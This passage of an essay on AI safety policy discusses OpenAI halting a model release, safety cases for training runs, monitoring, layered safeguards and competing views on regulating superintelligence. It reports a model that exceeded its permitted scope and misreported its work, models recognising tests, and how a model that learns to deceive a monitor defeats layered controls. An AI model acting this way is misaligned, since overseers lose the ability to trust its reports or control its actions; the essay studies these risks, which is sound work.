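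Here OpenAI found the model's faults through its own testing and stopped the model before any customer could use it, which is what those who favour correcting one model at a time hope for. But OpenAI already knew that models could exceed their instructions and misreport their work, so it knew to test for both. The decision shows that developers can catch foreseen kinds of failure before release, but it is little evidence that they would catch a kind they had not thought of.

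The case also illustrates the tension Carlsmith describes between pursuing a goal and respecting limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to train a model to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that she described safety and alignment as involving a trade-off. OpenAI had caught the failure but had not repaired it, because it did not yet know what had caused the decline.

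### Safety cases

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to argue that a training run is safe before continuing it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) notes that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power. Also in 2024, Anthropic wrote that probably nobody can give a mathematical guarantee that an AI system is safe in the real world. It said a safety case would ideally support a limit on the probability of catastrophe instead.

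OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats a full safety case as something to work towards, and admits that making one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of capability brings its own complexity. AI developers have no theory of what goal the next training run will produce that is comparable to the physical laws engineers can rely on from one aircraft to the next.

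The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines on alignment, containment and monitoring. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which such recognition would block further progress. These measures address the weakness in clean test records if developers can measure recognition accurately. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use inside or outside the company.

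The journalist 卜 describes other rules in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A member of another team must look for holes in the safety case, independently assess the risk, and write a dissenting report. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI should start a plan for pausing all the affected runs.

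An automatic pause can help with an unforeseen failure because it requires someone or something to detect that something is wrong, but not to predict the failure. A dissenting report helps if the dissenter thinks of something the training team missed. Neither helps with a fault that the monitors miss and nobody imagines. thezvi calls the guidelines a good list to aim for, but he worries about relying on a list of risks and doubts that following all the guidelines would make a sufficiently advanced system safe. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if safeguards stop it. This seems wise, because a blocked attempt reveals as much about the learned goal as a successful one and does much less harm.

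### What each side would do

Carlsmith would give many systems narrower goals. A system that monitors others for suspicious behaviour, for example, can do its job without caring about anything that happens next year, so it has less to gain from acquiring power. Narrower goals limit the damage from a wrong goal but rule out some of the most profitable uses, such as running a business for years. For those uses, he would want systems that accept correction and shutdown, with safeguards that limit what they can do.

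OpenAI relies heavily on such safeguards during training. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that OpenAI cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. The company therefore trains its most advanced models without live internet access, monitors them, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. A model must pass a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before public release.

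Several layers of protection can be easier to verify than one. Suppose a model fails in one dangerous task out of 1,000, and a monitor misses one failure out of 100. If these errors are independent, harm occurs in one dangerous task out of 100,000. About 3,000 clean tests of the model and 300 of the monitor would support these rates, whereas showing that the model alone was this reliable would take about 300,000. But a model that has learned to deceive the monitor will defeat both layers, and multiplying the two rates will greatly understate the risk.

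Staged release lets developers discover problems while few people depend on a model. It also puts more of the burden on training, since alignment, according to OpenAI, becomes increasingly important as models gain broader access. A model that has behaved well without internet access is still untested with it. Outside checks may reveal problems that a company has overlooked. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, one of which will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but says the assessors' access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

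Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become more common until there are shared safety standards. A slowdown gives developers more time to find the causes of failures such as those in GPT-6.1 Astra, but it helps only with failures they can observe.

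Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. They expect narrower goals, monitoring and staged release to fail once a system can outwit the people using them, and they do not think anyone will get a second attempt. A ban would not require anyone to foresee how such a system would fail, but governments would have to enforce it across many countries, and people would give up whatever benefits a safe superintelligence could have brought.
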